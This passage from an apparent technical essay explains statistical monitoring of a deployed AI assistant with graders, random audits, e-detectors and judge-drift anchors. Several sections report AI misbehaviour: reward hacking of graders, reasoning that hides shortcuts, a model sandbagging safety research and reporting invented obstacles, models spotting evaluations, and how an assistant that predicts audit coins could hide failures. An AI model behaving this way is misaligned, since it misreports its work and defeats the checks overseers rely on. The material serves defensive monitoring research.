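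One reason for the small gains is that, as with corrected scores, the grader widens the range that an exact bound must allow for. With a weight of 1, the range is −1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the delay when the failure rate is above the limit from the start. One of their simulations uses a failure rate of 50% and a limit of 42%. With these values, a 20% error level for the running average and the best choice of λ, the formula gives a delay of about 150 steps for labels alone. Adding a grader that agrees with the labels 87% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, reduces the variance by 40%, but the delay is still about 150 steps because of the wider range. With 95% agreement, the delay falls to about 105 steps.

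Some of this delay is avoidable. Zhang and colleagues rescale their estimates by the full range of 3, but the lower bound only has to allow for how far an estimate can fall below its prediction, which is at most 2. Rescaling by 2 would reduce the delay with the 87% grader from 150 steps to about 125.

The error level of 25% is also high for a company that would withdraw a product after an alarm. In runs without a harmful change, false alarms stayed below 15%, so the bound is somewhat cautious. But lowering the total to 5%, split in the same proportions, would double the delay given by the formula.

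### Fewer false alarms or faster detection

Both of these monitors limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which is a strict requirement over a deployment of several years. A company may accept a false alarm every few months if it learns about real problems sooner. It can then control the average run length instead, which is the average time until a false alarm when nothing has gone wrong.

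To see why the choice matters, suppose a gambler uses corrected scores to bet that the failure rate is above 8%, with λ = 0.04 throughout. If the true rate is 5% for the first 10,000 answers, the gambler will typically have less than a millionth of the original stake left by then. If the rate then rises to 12%, the gambler must win back everything lost before the wealth can signal a problem.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, avoid this by starting a new game at every observation. An e-detector is a non-negative running quantity $M_n$ that satisfies

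$$E[M_\tau] \le E[\tau]$$

at every stopping time τ as long as no change has occurred. The company raises the alarm when $M_n$ first reaches 1/α. The proof that this works takes one line. At the time N of the alarm, $M_N$ is at least 1/α, so the average of N is at least 1/α too. In this setting α is a rate of false alarms, not the probability of ever having one.

For a limit of m on the failure rate, one such detector follows the rule

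$$M_n = \bigl(1+\lambda(Z_n-m)\bigr)\,(M_{n-1}+1), \qquad M_0=0$$

Before each answer, the gambler adds one new unit to the pot and bets the whole pot. If the failure rate never exceeds m, the pot contains at most n units on average after n answers. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts version. A related version, CUSUM, replaces $M_{n-1}+1$ with the larger of $M_{n-1}$ and 1, so it follows only the most successful game. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version because, with the same threshold, it never raises the alarm later than CUSUM.

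They also describe how to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The gambler adds ever smaller amounts that total at most one unit, instead of adding one unit each time. A game that starts later has less money, so it takes longer to reach the threshold. The delay in detecting a change therefore grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

The table compares approximate detection delays for the billing assistant when its failure rate rises from 5% to 12% and the limit is 8%. The company audits one answer in ten. After the change, the grader misses failures in 4% of answers and wrongly flags another 1%. Both e-detectors use λ = 0.04, and the one with shrinking stakes adds 1/(j(j+1)) units at answer j.

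| Monitor | False alarms | Delay if the change follows 10,000 answers | Delay if it follows 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | More than 7,500 answers | More than 75,000 answers |
| E-detector with shrinking stakes | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | About 12,000 answers | About 16,000 answers |
| E-detector with equal stakes | At least 100,000 answers apart on average | About 3,500 answers | About 3,500 answers |

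The running average rises slowly because old successes dilute the new failures. Its figures include only the time it takes to reach 8%, and the alarm would come later.

If the rate stays within the limit, the probability that the equal-stakes detector raises a false alarm during the first n answers is at most nα, which is 5% for the first 5,000 answers in the example. I think a company should normally prefer this kind of guarantee if an alarm leads to an investigation. A lifetime bound makes more sense if an alarm leads to a step that is hard to reverse, such as permanently withdrawing the assistant.

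The e-detector and the running average also respond to different problems. Suppose the assistant's failure rate exceeds 8% for a week and then returns to 5%. That week counts as a violation for the e-detector, but an alarm based on the running average would be false if the average never reached 8%.

Shin and colleagues demonstrated their method on eight seasons of Cleveland Cavaliers basketball results. They looked for a change from losing by at least one point on average to winning by more than one, with false alarms at least 1,000 games apart on average. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points. The detector found the improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after the star player LeBron James returned.

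### Comparing recent answers with older ones

The e-detector needs a limit chosen in advance. A company that wants to know whether its assistant has got worse may not have one. It could instead raise an alarm when a new confidence interval doesn't overlap an earlier one. This keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below α, but *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shows that the detection delay grows roughly with the square root of the time before the change.

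Their solution is to build a second confidence sequence at every step, starting with the latest observation and working back in time. The first intervals of this backward sequence reflect only recent data, while the ordinary forward sequence still reflects mostly old data. The company raises the alarm when any interval in one sequence doesn't overlap some interval in the other. To detect only harmful changes, it compares the upper ends of the forward intervals with the lower ends of the backward ones.

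If each sequence has error level α, the average run length is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. An error level of 0.1% guarantees an average of only about 500 observations between false alarms. To guarantee 100,000, the company needs an error level of about 0.0005%. Such a small level widens the intervals only moderately, as with the shares given to checkpoints.

The expected delay is at most about three times the number of new observations needed to make the two intervals narrow enough to separate. This bound assumes that the forward sequence contained the original rate up to the change, and it doesn't grow as the monitor runs longer. The delay is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the change, so a rise of 1 percentage point takes about four times as long to detect as a rise of 2 points. Shekhar and Ramdas confirmed this pattern in simulations. In one run, the mean of normally distributed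 data with a standard deviation of 1 rose by 0.4 after 800 observations, and the alarm came 464 observations later.

The method can't detect a change that comes too soon after launch, because it needs enough earlier data to estimate the original rate. It also assumes that the rate is constant before the change. A company that retrains its grader on the audits can't simply apply the method to corrected scores, because the method also reads them backwards, from newest to oldest. It reaches each score after scores from a later grader, which may have been trained on the audit result used to correct that score. The scores therefore no longer have the right average given those already read.

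Csillag and colleagues used a related method by the same two researchers, which starts a new forward sequence at every step. It reads the data only in their original order, so the grader can keep learning. They applied it to the forest-cover classifier from their earlier test. Starting 30% of the way through the stream, they randomly switched labels with a probability that rose from 21% to 36% by the end. The prediction-powered detector found the change, but the same method using only labels did not. They show a single run and don't report the delay, so the result shows that grades can make a change detectable but not how much time they save.

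### Monitoring without audits

Sometimes the true verdicts arrive too late to be useful. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays a loan. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. They use labelled data from before deployment to choose a threshold, and flag any case whose predicted error exceeds it. After deployment, they track the share of flagged cases and raise the alarm when it rises too far.

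An error predictor doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it usually ranks large errors above small ones. Amoukou and colleagues tested this on data about house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. To simulate a change, they left certain groups out of the training data and gradually brought them back. Their predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but the flags still caught between 40% and 90% of the cases with large errors. On the original data, less than 20% of the flags were wrong. After the simulated changes, this share was almost always below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%.

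Amoukou and colleagues' guarantee against false alarms requires that the share of all cases that are wrongly flagged be no higher than it was before deployment. Their experiments only partly support this assumption, because they measured wrong flags as a share of flagged cases, not of all cases. If twice as many cases are flagged and the same fraction of flags is wrong, the share of all cases that are wrongly flagged doubles and the assumption fails. They acknowledge that the assumption won't always hold exactly, but found only small violations in realistic settings.

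*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) covers models that keep updating themselves on unlabelled data. These updates can help a model cope with new conditions, but they can also make its accuracy collapse without any visible sign. Schirmer and colleagues flag a prediction when the model's confidence in it falls below a threshold, which they choose again for each new version of the model using the original labelled data.

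Their bound uses the fact that the share of outputs that are failures equals the share flagged, minus the share wrongly flagged, plus the share that are failures but weren't flagged. They assume that, on average over time, the share wrongly flagged rises above its original level by no more than the share of missed failures. The failure rate is then at least the share currently flagged minus the share originally flagged in error. This assumption is weaker than that of Amoukou and colleagues, but the company still can't check it without new labels.

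Suppose that before deployment the assistant failed on 5% of answers. The company correctly flagged 4% of answers as failures, missed the other 1%, and wrongly flagged 2%, so it flagged 6% in total. If the share of flagged answers later rises to 12%, the bound puts the failure rate at 10% or more. But if the rise happened because customers started to phrase their questions differently, which made the assistant less confident but no less accurate, then wrong flags would make up 8 of the 12 points, the failure rate would still be 5%, and the alarm would be false. If the assistant instead became confidently wrong, its failures would rise while the share of flagged answers stayed the same, so there would be no alarm.

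Schirmer and colleagues report that their monitor reliably detected harmful changes, without false alarms, across a range of datasets and updating methods. In Zhang and colleagues' test with increasingly noisy images, the error rate crossed the limit at step 600, but the same kind of monitor had still not raised an alarm when the test ended much later. The monitor with one true label per step had raised an alarm by about step 760. When labels are available only at some steps, Zhang and colleagues suggest using the label-free bound for the steps in between, though the combined guarantee then depends on the same assumption about wrong flags.

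A company that can do any audits should therefore use a label-free monitor to trigger extra ones, while continuing to audit a random sample. The extra audits will soon show whether the monitor's flags are wrong, and the random sample can still reveal errors that the assistant makes with confidence.

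## What happens when the model learns to exploit the grader?

Companies often train an assistant by rewarding answers that a grader scores well. If the grader misses some kinds of error, training can push the assistant towards making them, so that the grader accepts more wrong answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. Using a separate grader for monitoring only partly protects against it, because language models tend to miss the same errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that nine leading judge models made such similar errors that together they were about as informative as two independent ones.

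### An exploited grader in the 5% example

Suppose the assistant fails on 5% of answers and the audit probability is 0.1. At first, the grader misses failures in 2% of answers and wrongly flags another 1%. Training then teaches the assistant to fail in ways the grader overlooks, until the grader misses failures in 4.5% of answers, while the total failure rate stays at 5%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
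| True failure rate | 5% | 5% |
| Share of answers the grader flags | 4% | 1.5% |
| Average correction from audits | +1 point | +3.5 points |
| Average corrected score | 5% | 5% |
| Variance per output | 0.32 | 0.54 |

The corrected score still averages 5%, because audits now find more than twice as many failures that the grader missed, and each one still scores 10. Someone who watched only the grades would conclude that failures had fallen by more than half.

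The company loses precision instead. The variance is now 0.0475 + 9 × 0.055, or about 0.54. To get an interval of the same width, the company needs 71% more outputs and audits than before. The variance for audits alone is 0.475, so the company also needs 14% more than if it ignored the grader.

This loss is limited as long as the failure rate stays the same, because the grader can't miss more failures than the assistant makes. A grader that passes everything is hardly worse than no grader. Any further damage comes from wrong flags, which add 0.09 for each percentage point.

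In practice the failure rate may rise too, because training no longer discourages failures that the grader passes. If it rises from 5% to 12%, the e-detector with equal stakes and a limit of 8% takes about 3,500 answers to raise the alarm when the grader misses 4 of the 12 percentage points of failures, and about 5,000 when it misses 11.5. In the second case, the share of answers that the grader flags falls from 4% to 1.5%.

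### Which assumptions carry the guarantee

The corrected score has the right average if the audit probability is known and positive, the random draw is independent of the output and its verdict, the verdict is correct, and the grade doesn't depend on that verdict. These conditions don't require the grader to be accurate, so they still hold when an assistant fools only the grader.

The interval built on those scores may need further assumptions. For example, the confidence sequence of Gao and colleagues assumes that the outputs, grades and verdicts all come from one unchanging distribution, which rules out an assistant that is still learning. The empirical-Bernstein sequence for the running average does not need this assumption. Betting on corrected scores also works if the failure rate is constant, even while the grader gets worse. Zhang and colleagues prove their limit on false alarms without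 assuming anything about the grader's quality.

Methods that take the average grade and the average disagreement from different outputs give wrong estimates. Suppose the company measured the grader's bias before the exploitation, when it was +1 percentage point, and keeps adding that to the current grades. Its estimate will be 1.5% + 1% = 2.5%, half the true rate of 5%. If it combines an old pool of grades with new audits, it gets 4% + 3.5% = 7.5%. More data would make these estimates more precise without correcting them. The grades and the audits have to come from the same period.

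### Relying less on a grader that has got worse

The company can limit the loss of precision by giving the grades a weight η, as in PPI++. The score becomes

$$Z_t=\eta_t f_t+\frac{\xi_t}{\pi}\,(y_t-\eta_t f_t)$$

and its variance is

$$\theta(1-\theta)+\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,E\bigl[(y-\eta f)^2\bigr]$$

When grades are 0 or 1, the best weight is the share of flags that are correct. This share falls from 3 in 4 to 1 in 3 once the model learns to exploit the grader.

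| Weight on the grades | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 (best before) | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 0.33 (best after) | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the best weight, using the exploited grader is almost no worse than using audits alone. A lower weight also allows larger bets that the error rate is above a candidate value, as limiting the grades does.

The grade's weight has to be predictable, so it can't depend on the result of the current audit. If the company dropped the grade whenever an audit showed it to be wrong, a missed failure would still score 10, but a false flag would score 0 instead of −9, and the estimate would settle at 5.9% instead of 5%.

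A weight that uses only past data lags behind a sudden change. At a failure rate of 5%, the 60 labels in Zhang and colleagues' window would contain three failures on average, too few to set a weight, so this company would need a longer window. If it used the last 1,000 audits, which take 10,000 answers to collect, the weight would still be about 0.64 by the 5,000th answer after the exploitation began. Zhang and colleagues' main experiments don't include a sudden grader failure, but the table suggests that the lag adds little variance here. The old weight of 0.75 gives a variance of 0.51, only 5% above the lowest available.

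Out-of-date bets can do more damage. A company that divides the gambler's expected edge by a variance of 0.32, when the true figure has risen to 0.54, bets 1.7 times the right amount, and the wealth grows about half as fast as it would with the right bet. Estimating the variance from more recent data would help, but it would make the bets noisier in quiet periods.

### How much accuracy graders lose in training

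Gupta and Joshi report that one grader rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. This drop is comparable to a fall from catching 60% of failures to catching 10%.

Researchers have concluded that the kind of grader error matters more than how often it occurs. In one experiment, a model trained with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the flips. In another, the grader wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word. The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. The variance formula contains only the total error rate, so it does not distinguish random errors from exploitable ones. The distinction matters for monitoring because exploitable errors become more common as training continues.

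Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured this growth in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, using a grader that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the grader had just started to credit and asked three leading models whether the answers met them. With a weak grader, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

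These percentages cover only newly credited criteria, so they measure how much of the apparent progress is false, not the grader's overall error rate. The reference is a panel of three models that agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. Because a credit counted as wrong only if all three models rejected it, the percentages are probably too low. Results on a separate medical benchmark also suggest that some of the progress was false. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

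Choosing a strong grader therefore helps, but a test before training may not identify it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly. At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories. But when the judges were used to train story-writing models, the direct ones led to better peak performance in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's rating from a larger reference judge fell from a peak of 803 to 501, on a scale like the one used for chess players, while the training judge's rating of it rose. The reference judge had learned from readers' votes and agreed with them 79% of the time on human-written stories, but that figure doesn't establish how well it judged the trained model's stories.

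*CogEvol* (2026), one of a few studies with human ratings, trains models to build educational web pages. The training reward averaged 0.54 on 128 pages that people rated at 0.25 on the same scale. The reward ranked the pages much as people did (a rank correlation of 0.75), so a grader can be useful for comparing outputs and still be badly wrong about their overall level of quality, which is what a failure rate measures. The comparison covers only one point in time, so it doesn't show whether the gap grew.

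*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. Its three authors rated 150 responses for harmfulness without knowing which model or training step had produced them. The evaluation judge, which was separate from the judge that supplied the reward, agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another. However, it too rated some kinds of response as less harmful than people did.

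*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates many grader errors. But it uses leading models as its reference and acknowledges that shared biases may matter as the outputs change. Both positions are compatible with the controlled experiments, because training can tolerate a lot of noise but much less of an error that the model can trigger at will.

Giving the evaluator a few trusted answers during training may also keep the model from learning to exploit it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's accuracy collapsed late in training while its reward kept rising. The collapse did not occur when the evaluator had the true answers for 10% or even 1% of the prompts. A company that already pays for human audits could give some of the verdicts to the evaluator.

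### When the grader sees less than the model does

Some graders read the model's written reasoning as well as its answer, but training can make that reasoning a less accurate account of what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026). Wording related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

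If those features track real shortcuts, a grader that noticed only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have reported a fall of about 10% in shortcut use when it had risen by 26%. The run was small and not part of any production model. A more artificial experiment gave a larger effect. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues rewarded models for following hints that pointed to wrong answers. After training, 88% of responses exploited a hint without admitting it, compared with 6% when the researchers had first taught the models to acknowledge such hints.

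Giving a grader more text can make it worse at catching violations. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute ran a simulation in which one OpenAI model monitored another for violations. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The number of cases is not public, and nobody has explained why the monitor missed more, but one possibility is that the reasoning contained persuasive excuses.

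One precaution is to keep the monitoring grader out of training. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor whose verdicts feed into the reward may be useful early in training but miss bad behavior later. According to a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training directly against its monitors. Such precautions preserve the precision that a good grader adds, but the interval is valid without them.

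### Rare failures that the grader always passes

A valid interval for the failure rate can fail to reveal a rare but serious error. Suppose that once in 10,000 answers the assistant shows a customer somebody else's bill, and that the grader always passes these answers. Over 100,000 answers, the error would affect ten customers on average, and experts auditing one answer in ten would see about one of those cases. If the error became ten times as common, the failure rate would rise by only 0.09 percentage points, which is too small to detect with an interval that extends 2 points either side of the estimate.

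The company can run a separate confidence sequence for serious errors, but finding none is weak evidence that they are rare. If 10,000 answers produce no flags and 1,000 audits find no serious errors, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the serious error rate is about 0.3%, or 30 in every 10,000.

Exploitation makes this harder if the company mainly audits answers its grader is unsure about, because an assistant that learns to make the grader confident also lowers its chance of being audited. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) shows that every item that could turn out worse than predicted needs a positive chance of being labelled, and that designs aimed at minimising variance rarely label the items a judge is sure of. If the company audited confident passes with probability 1% instead of 10%, the 4.5 points of missed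 failures would add about 4.5 to the variance instead of 0.4. The estimate would stay unbiased, but it would depend on rare audits that each score 100.

Some failures also look harmless one at a time. During ordinary use, OpenAI's researchers noticed that when GPT-6 Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's statement that its monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment. To confirm and measure the problem, OpenAI compared the model's results across many matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the task was presented as safety research and 16% when it was presented as capabilities work.

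### Keeping the audit coin hidden

So far the assistant has fooled only the grader. If it can also tell which answers will be audited, the guarantee fails. Let $y^1$ and $f^1$ be the verdict and the grade for the answer it gives when the coin selects it for audit, and $y^0$ and $f^0$ those for the answer it gives otherwise. The corrected score then averages

$$y^1+(1-\pi)(f^0-f^1)$$

Suppose 10% of answers are audited, and the assistant fails on 1% of answers when it expects an audit and on 5% otherwise. The true failure rate is 4.6%. If the grader passes everything, the estimate is 1%, the failure rate on audited answers alone. With a perfect grader, the estimate would be correct, at 1% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.6%. Validity therefore depends on the grader's accuracy in this case, though it does not elsewhere in the argument. An assistant that can both fool the grader and predict the coin that selects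 audits can hide almost all its failures.

The company should therefore toss the coin after the output is complete, which for a multi-step agent means after the last step. The experts must check the stored output itself, since rerunning the request gives the assistant a second chance to behave well. The random numbers should be secret and hard to predict, so that the assistant can't work out the result in advance.

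It does much less harm for the assistant to know the probability of an audit than to know the result of the coin flip that decides it. Suppose the company audits half of the assistant's answers to business customers and 2% of those to private customers, and the assistant takes more care with businesses. Each audited correction for a private customer counts 50 times, so the estimate is still right on average, though noisy. It also doesn't matter if the assistant learns which earlier answers the experts checked, as long as the next coin flip is independent of them.

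The correction fails where the probability of an audit is zero. A company that audits only in a test environment therefore learns nothing certain about deployment, and models often seem to recognise tests. Exame reports on an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use of OpenAI's coding tool. These statements don't prove that the models changed their behaviour, but the difference in rates shows that they distinguish between the two settings.

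The resulting error can go in either direction. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model refused harmful requests from ordinary users but complied when it read in a prompt that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. Tests of that model could overstate how badly it behaves in deployment.

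A company can easily check for some leaks. If the coin is independent of the output, the grader should flag audited and unaudited answers at the same rate, apart from chance. In the original billing data, it flagged 55 of the 1,000 audited answers (5.5%) and 567 of the other 9,000 (6.3%). The difference is about one standard error, so it shows no sign of a leak. The company can make the same comparison for answer length, response time or anything else it records for every output. These comparisons can reveal a change in behaviour even when the grader passes every answer.

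## What if the auditors, or the judge standing in for them, change or err?

Every method so far takes the audit verdict as the truth and uses it to correct the grader's mistakes. Nothing in the corrected score corrects mistakes in the audits themselves, so a poor auditor shifts the interval away from the true error rate, whereas a poor grader only widens it.

### How an audit error reaches the estimate

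Write $a_t$ for the verdict the auditor gives on output t and $y_t$ for the correct one. With $a_t$ in the corrected score, the grade still cancels, which leaves

$$E[Z_t \mid \text{past}] = E[a_t \mid \text{past}] = \theta + b, \qquad b = E[a_t - y_t \mid \text{past}]$$

The bias b is the share of answers that the auditors would wrongly fail, minus the share they would wrongly pass. Raising the audit probability, doing more audits or improving the grader's accuracy doesn't change b.

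Suppose the assistant fails on 5% of answers and the experts overlook one failure in five. The estimate then settles at 4%. A wide interval may still contain the true rate of 5%, but it probably won't once it extends less than 1 point to either side of the estimate.

If the company knows that its experts err on at most 1% of answers, it can widen the interval by 1 percentage point at each end. In the billing example, the interval would grow from 6.7–10.6% to 5.7–11.6%, and the extra width would never shrink. The company would still need a trustworthy figure for the experts' errors. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 3.3% of the labels in widely used machine-learning benchmarks are wrong. Allowing for that error rate would widen the billing interval to 3.4–13.9%. The paper's own confidence sequences, used to check wildlife records, also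 take the expert's verdict as the truth.

Audit errors can change over time too. An interval for the running average then covers the average failure rate plus the average audit error. If a stricter team of experts takes over, the estimate rises just as it would if the assistant had got worse.

### Telling a changed judge from a worse product

A company that can't afford enough human audits may use a strong language model, the judge, in place of the auditors. The judge's supplier may update it without notice, so a falling score can mean either that the product got worse or that the judge got stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a monitor designed to tell the two apart.

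A cheap model acts as the grader and scores every item. The judge scores a random share, 30% in the main setting. Both give scores between 0 and 1 on several rubrics, such as correctness and coherence, and the monitor combines them using Csillag and colleagues' prediction-powered e-values. It runs a separate game for each pair of rubric and topic. In each game, the gambler bets that the average judge score has fallen more than 0.05 below its level before monitoring. Five rubrics and six topics make 30 games, so at an error level of 10%, the monitor raises the alarm when the wealth in any one game reaches 300.

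To this Li added 200 anchors, which are items that people scored before monitoring began. After every fifth item in the stream, the monitor picks one anchor at random and has the current judge score it again. Let u be the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $\bar u_0$ be its average over all the anchors at the start. A bet that the judge has become stricter multiplies the wealth by

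$$1+\lambda\,(\bar u_0-u)$$

and a bet that it has become more lenient reverses the sign. Two bets on each of five rubrics make ten games, so the threshold here is 100.

The monitor then compares the times of the two alarms. It attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm sounds before the main alarm or at most W items after it, where W is the guard window. It attributes the change to the product if the main alarm sounds and the anchor alarm has not sounded by the end of the window. If neither alarm sounds, it reports no change.

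Li proves four propositions about this design:

1. If the judge hasn't changed, the chance that the anchors ever raise an alarm is at most their error level. This follows from Ville's inequality, with the 10% split among the ten games.
2. Only a change in the judge can move the anchor scores, because the anchors and their human scores stay the same. If only the product gets worse, the monitor therefore blames the judge with probability at most 10%.
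3. If the judge has changed, the monitor blames the product only when the main alarm comes more than W items before the anchor alarm. A longer window or more frequent anchors make this less likely. Sampling the judge more often in the main games makes it more likely, because those games then react sooner to the changed judge.
4. The anchors never enter the main games, and the main games never affect the anchors. The company can therefore set the two budgets separately, although the race between the alarms still decides the verdict.

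### How well the anchors worked

Li tested the monitor on two public datasets with human scores, one of assistant answers and one of summaries. Each run used a stream of 1,200 items, and any change took effect after item 300. Li tested two real changes to the judge. Replacing it with another model, as a silent version update might, raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07. Telling the original model to score more strictly lowered most of the answer scores by 0.04 to 0.15 and the summary scores by 0.10 to 0.23.

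The table shows how many of 60 runs ended in each verdict, in the order no change, product, judge. The two rows with the stricter prompt use a guard window of 300 items.

| What changed | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 / 0 / 2 | 58 / 0 / 2 |
| Product only | 17 / 41 / 2 | 2 / 56 / 2 |
| Judge only, new version | 0 / 0 / 60 | 10 / 0 / 50 |
| Judge only, stricter prompt | 0 / 3 / 57 | 0 / 0 / 60 |
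| Product and stricter prompt | 0 / 7 / 53 | 0 / 0 / 60 |

With the stricter prompt, the monitor identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in all 120 on summaries. The anchors reacted after a median of 205 items on summaries, compared with 370 on assistant answers, because the shift on summaries was larger. With a window of only 50 items, the monitor identified the judge in 91 of the 120 runs on assistant answers.

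In 53 of those 110 runs, however, the product had also got worse. The monitor is designed to report only the change in the judge in such cases, because a changed judge makes the main alarm untrustworthy. A company that takes this report to mean its product is fine would miss a real decline, so it should withhold judgement on the product until it has a reliable judge again.

The new version of the judge was also an easier test because it gave higher scores. The main games can detect only falling scores, so it couldn't have triggered a false alarm about the product. Those runs show that the anchors can detect a subtle change, but only the runs with the stricter prompt test whether the anchors can detect a change in the judge before the main games raise a false alarm.

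If the judge re-scores the anchors too rarely, the main alarm can go off before they reveal a change in the judge. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring every 20 items, an artificial drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores was wrongly attributed to the product in 98 of 120 runs on assistant answers and 112 of 120 on summaries. The main alarm typically came about 300 items before the anchors could reveal the change. The rate of re-scoring probably matters more here than the number of anchors, because the monitor re-scores them one at a time regardless of the set's size. A larger set mainly makes the anchors more representative.

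Li compared the anchor games with a rolling z-test, which repeats an ordinary 5% test on recent anchor scores after each new score. When nothing had changed, the z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams of assistant answers and 67% of streams of summaries. Page–Hinkley, an older method for detecting changes, kept false alarms to 8% and 3% respectively after calibration on separate streams, but it detected the new judge version in only 8% and 40% of runs.

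Using a separate game for each topic also mattered. When Li planted a mild decline in one rubric for one topic, a monitor that pooled the topics never detected it, whether the judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of items. With separate games, the monitor almost never detected it at 10%, but did so in about half of the runs at 20% and in 70% at 30%.

The main setting cost about 0.64 times as much as having the judge score every item. The grader contributed 0.125, the judge's sample 0.30 and the anchors 0.20. The 300-item window raised the total to about 0.7 on assistant answers when the judge became stricter. A cheaper setting, at 0.21, missed most declines in the product. These figures exclude the cost of having people score the anchors.

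### What frozen anchors can't show

The human scores in the anchor test never change, so the average gap between them and the judge's scores moves only as far as the judge's average score does (half as far after rescaling). An alarm therefore means that the judge has changed, but not that it has become less accurate, since a more accurate new version could set off the same alarm. To find out whether the judge has become more or less accurate, the company must check whether the new scores are closer to the human ones than the old scores were.

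The guarantee also needs an exact starting average. Li's experiments replay stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gives an anchor the same score. A live language model may score the same item differently each time, which makes an average from a single pass slightly wrong. A monitor that runs for long enough will eventually flag this small error as a change. The company can prevent this by scoring each anchor several times at the start and betting only against shifts larger than a small tolerance.

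The problem is more serious when the judge stays the same but the outputs change. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" when a fixed judge agrees less with human evaluators because it faces new kinds of output. Suppose the billing assistant starts to support wrong answers with invented tariff clauses, and the judge accepts the clauses as real. The judge still scores the old anchors exactly as before and gives the new answers high scores, so neither the anchors nor the main games raise an alarm while the failure rate climbs.

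Li's second proposition doesn't rule this out. Under it, moving anchors imply that the judge has changed, but the judge could still be wrong about today's outputs while the anchors hold steady. The anchor games also pool all topics, so a change in the judge that affected only questions about refunds might go undetected.

The human standard can also change. If the company decides that an answer must now mention the customer's right to cancel, the old human scores no longer reflect its standard. Li recommends refreshing the anchors by having people rescore them. Each refresh needs a new starting average and a new set of games, with its own share of the error level, as when a company restarts a confidence sequence at each checkpoint. After the change, the failure rate also measures something different. To compare it with earlier figures, the company needs some answers that experts have judged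 under both standards.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system that uses fresh items instead. Each week, people label a sample of about 300 explanations, weighted towards newer items, where drift is most likely. The judge passes if its agreement with the majority label is no more than two standard deviations below the average human rater's. If it fails, the operators retune it and review the new version by hand before deploying it. Fresh labels can show when the judge misgrades new outputs. But applying a fixed threshold every week brings back the problem of repeated looks, and the weighting towards newer items biases the estimated overall rate unless the operators correct for it.

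### Auditing the judge as well

The company can repair the guarantee by having people audit a random part of the judge's work. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, developed a design of this kind for research projects in which ordinary coders label a sample of texts and an expert settles some of the labels. In monitoring, the judge can take the coders' place. Say that it checks an answer with probability π, and a human expert then checks the judge's verdict with probability ρ. Write f for the grade, j for the judge's verdict, y for the expert's, and ξ and ζ for the two coins. The score becomes

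$$Z = f+\frac{\xi}{\pi}(j-f)+\frac{\xi\,\zeta}{\pi\rho}(y-j)$$

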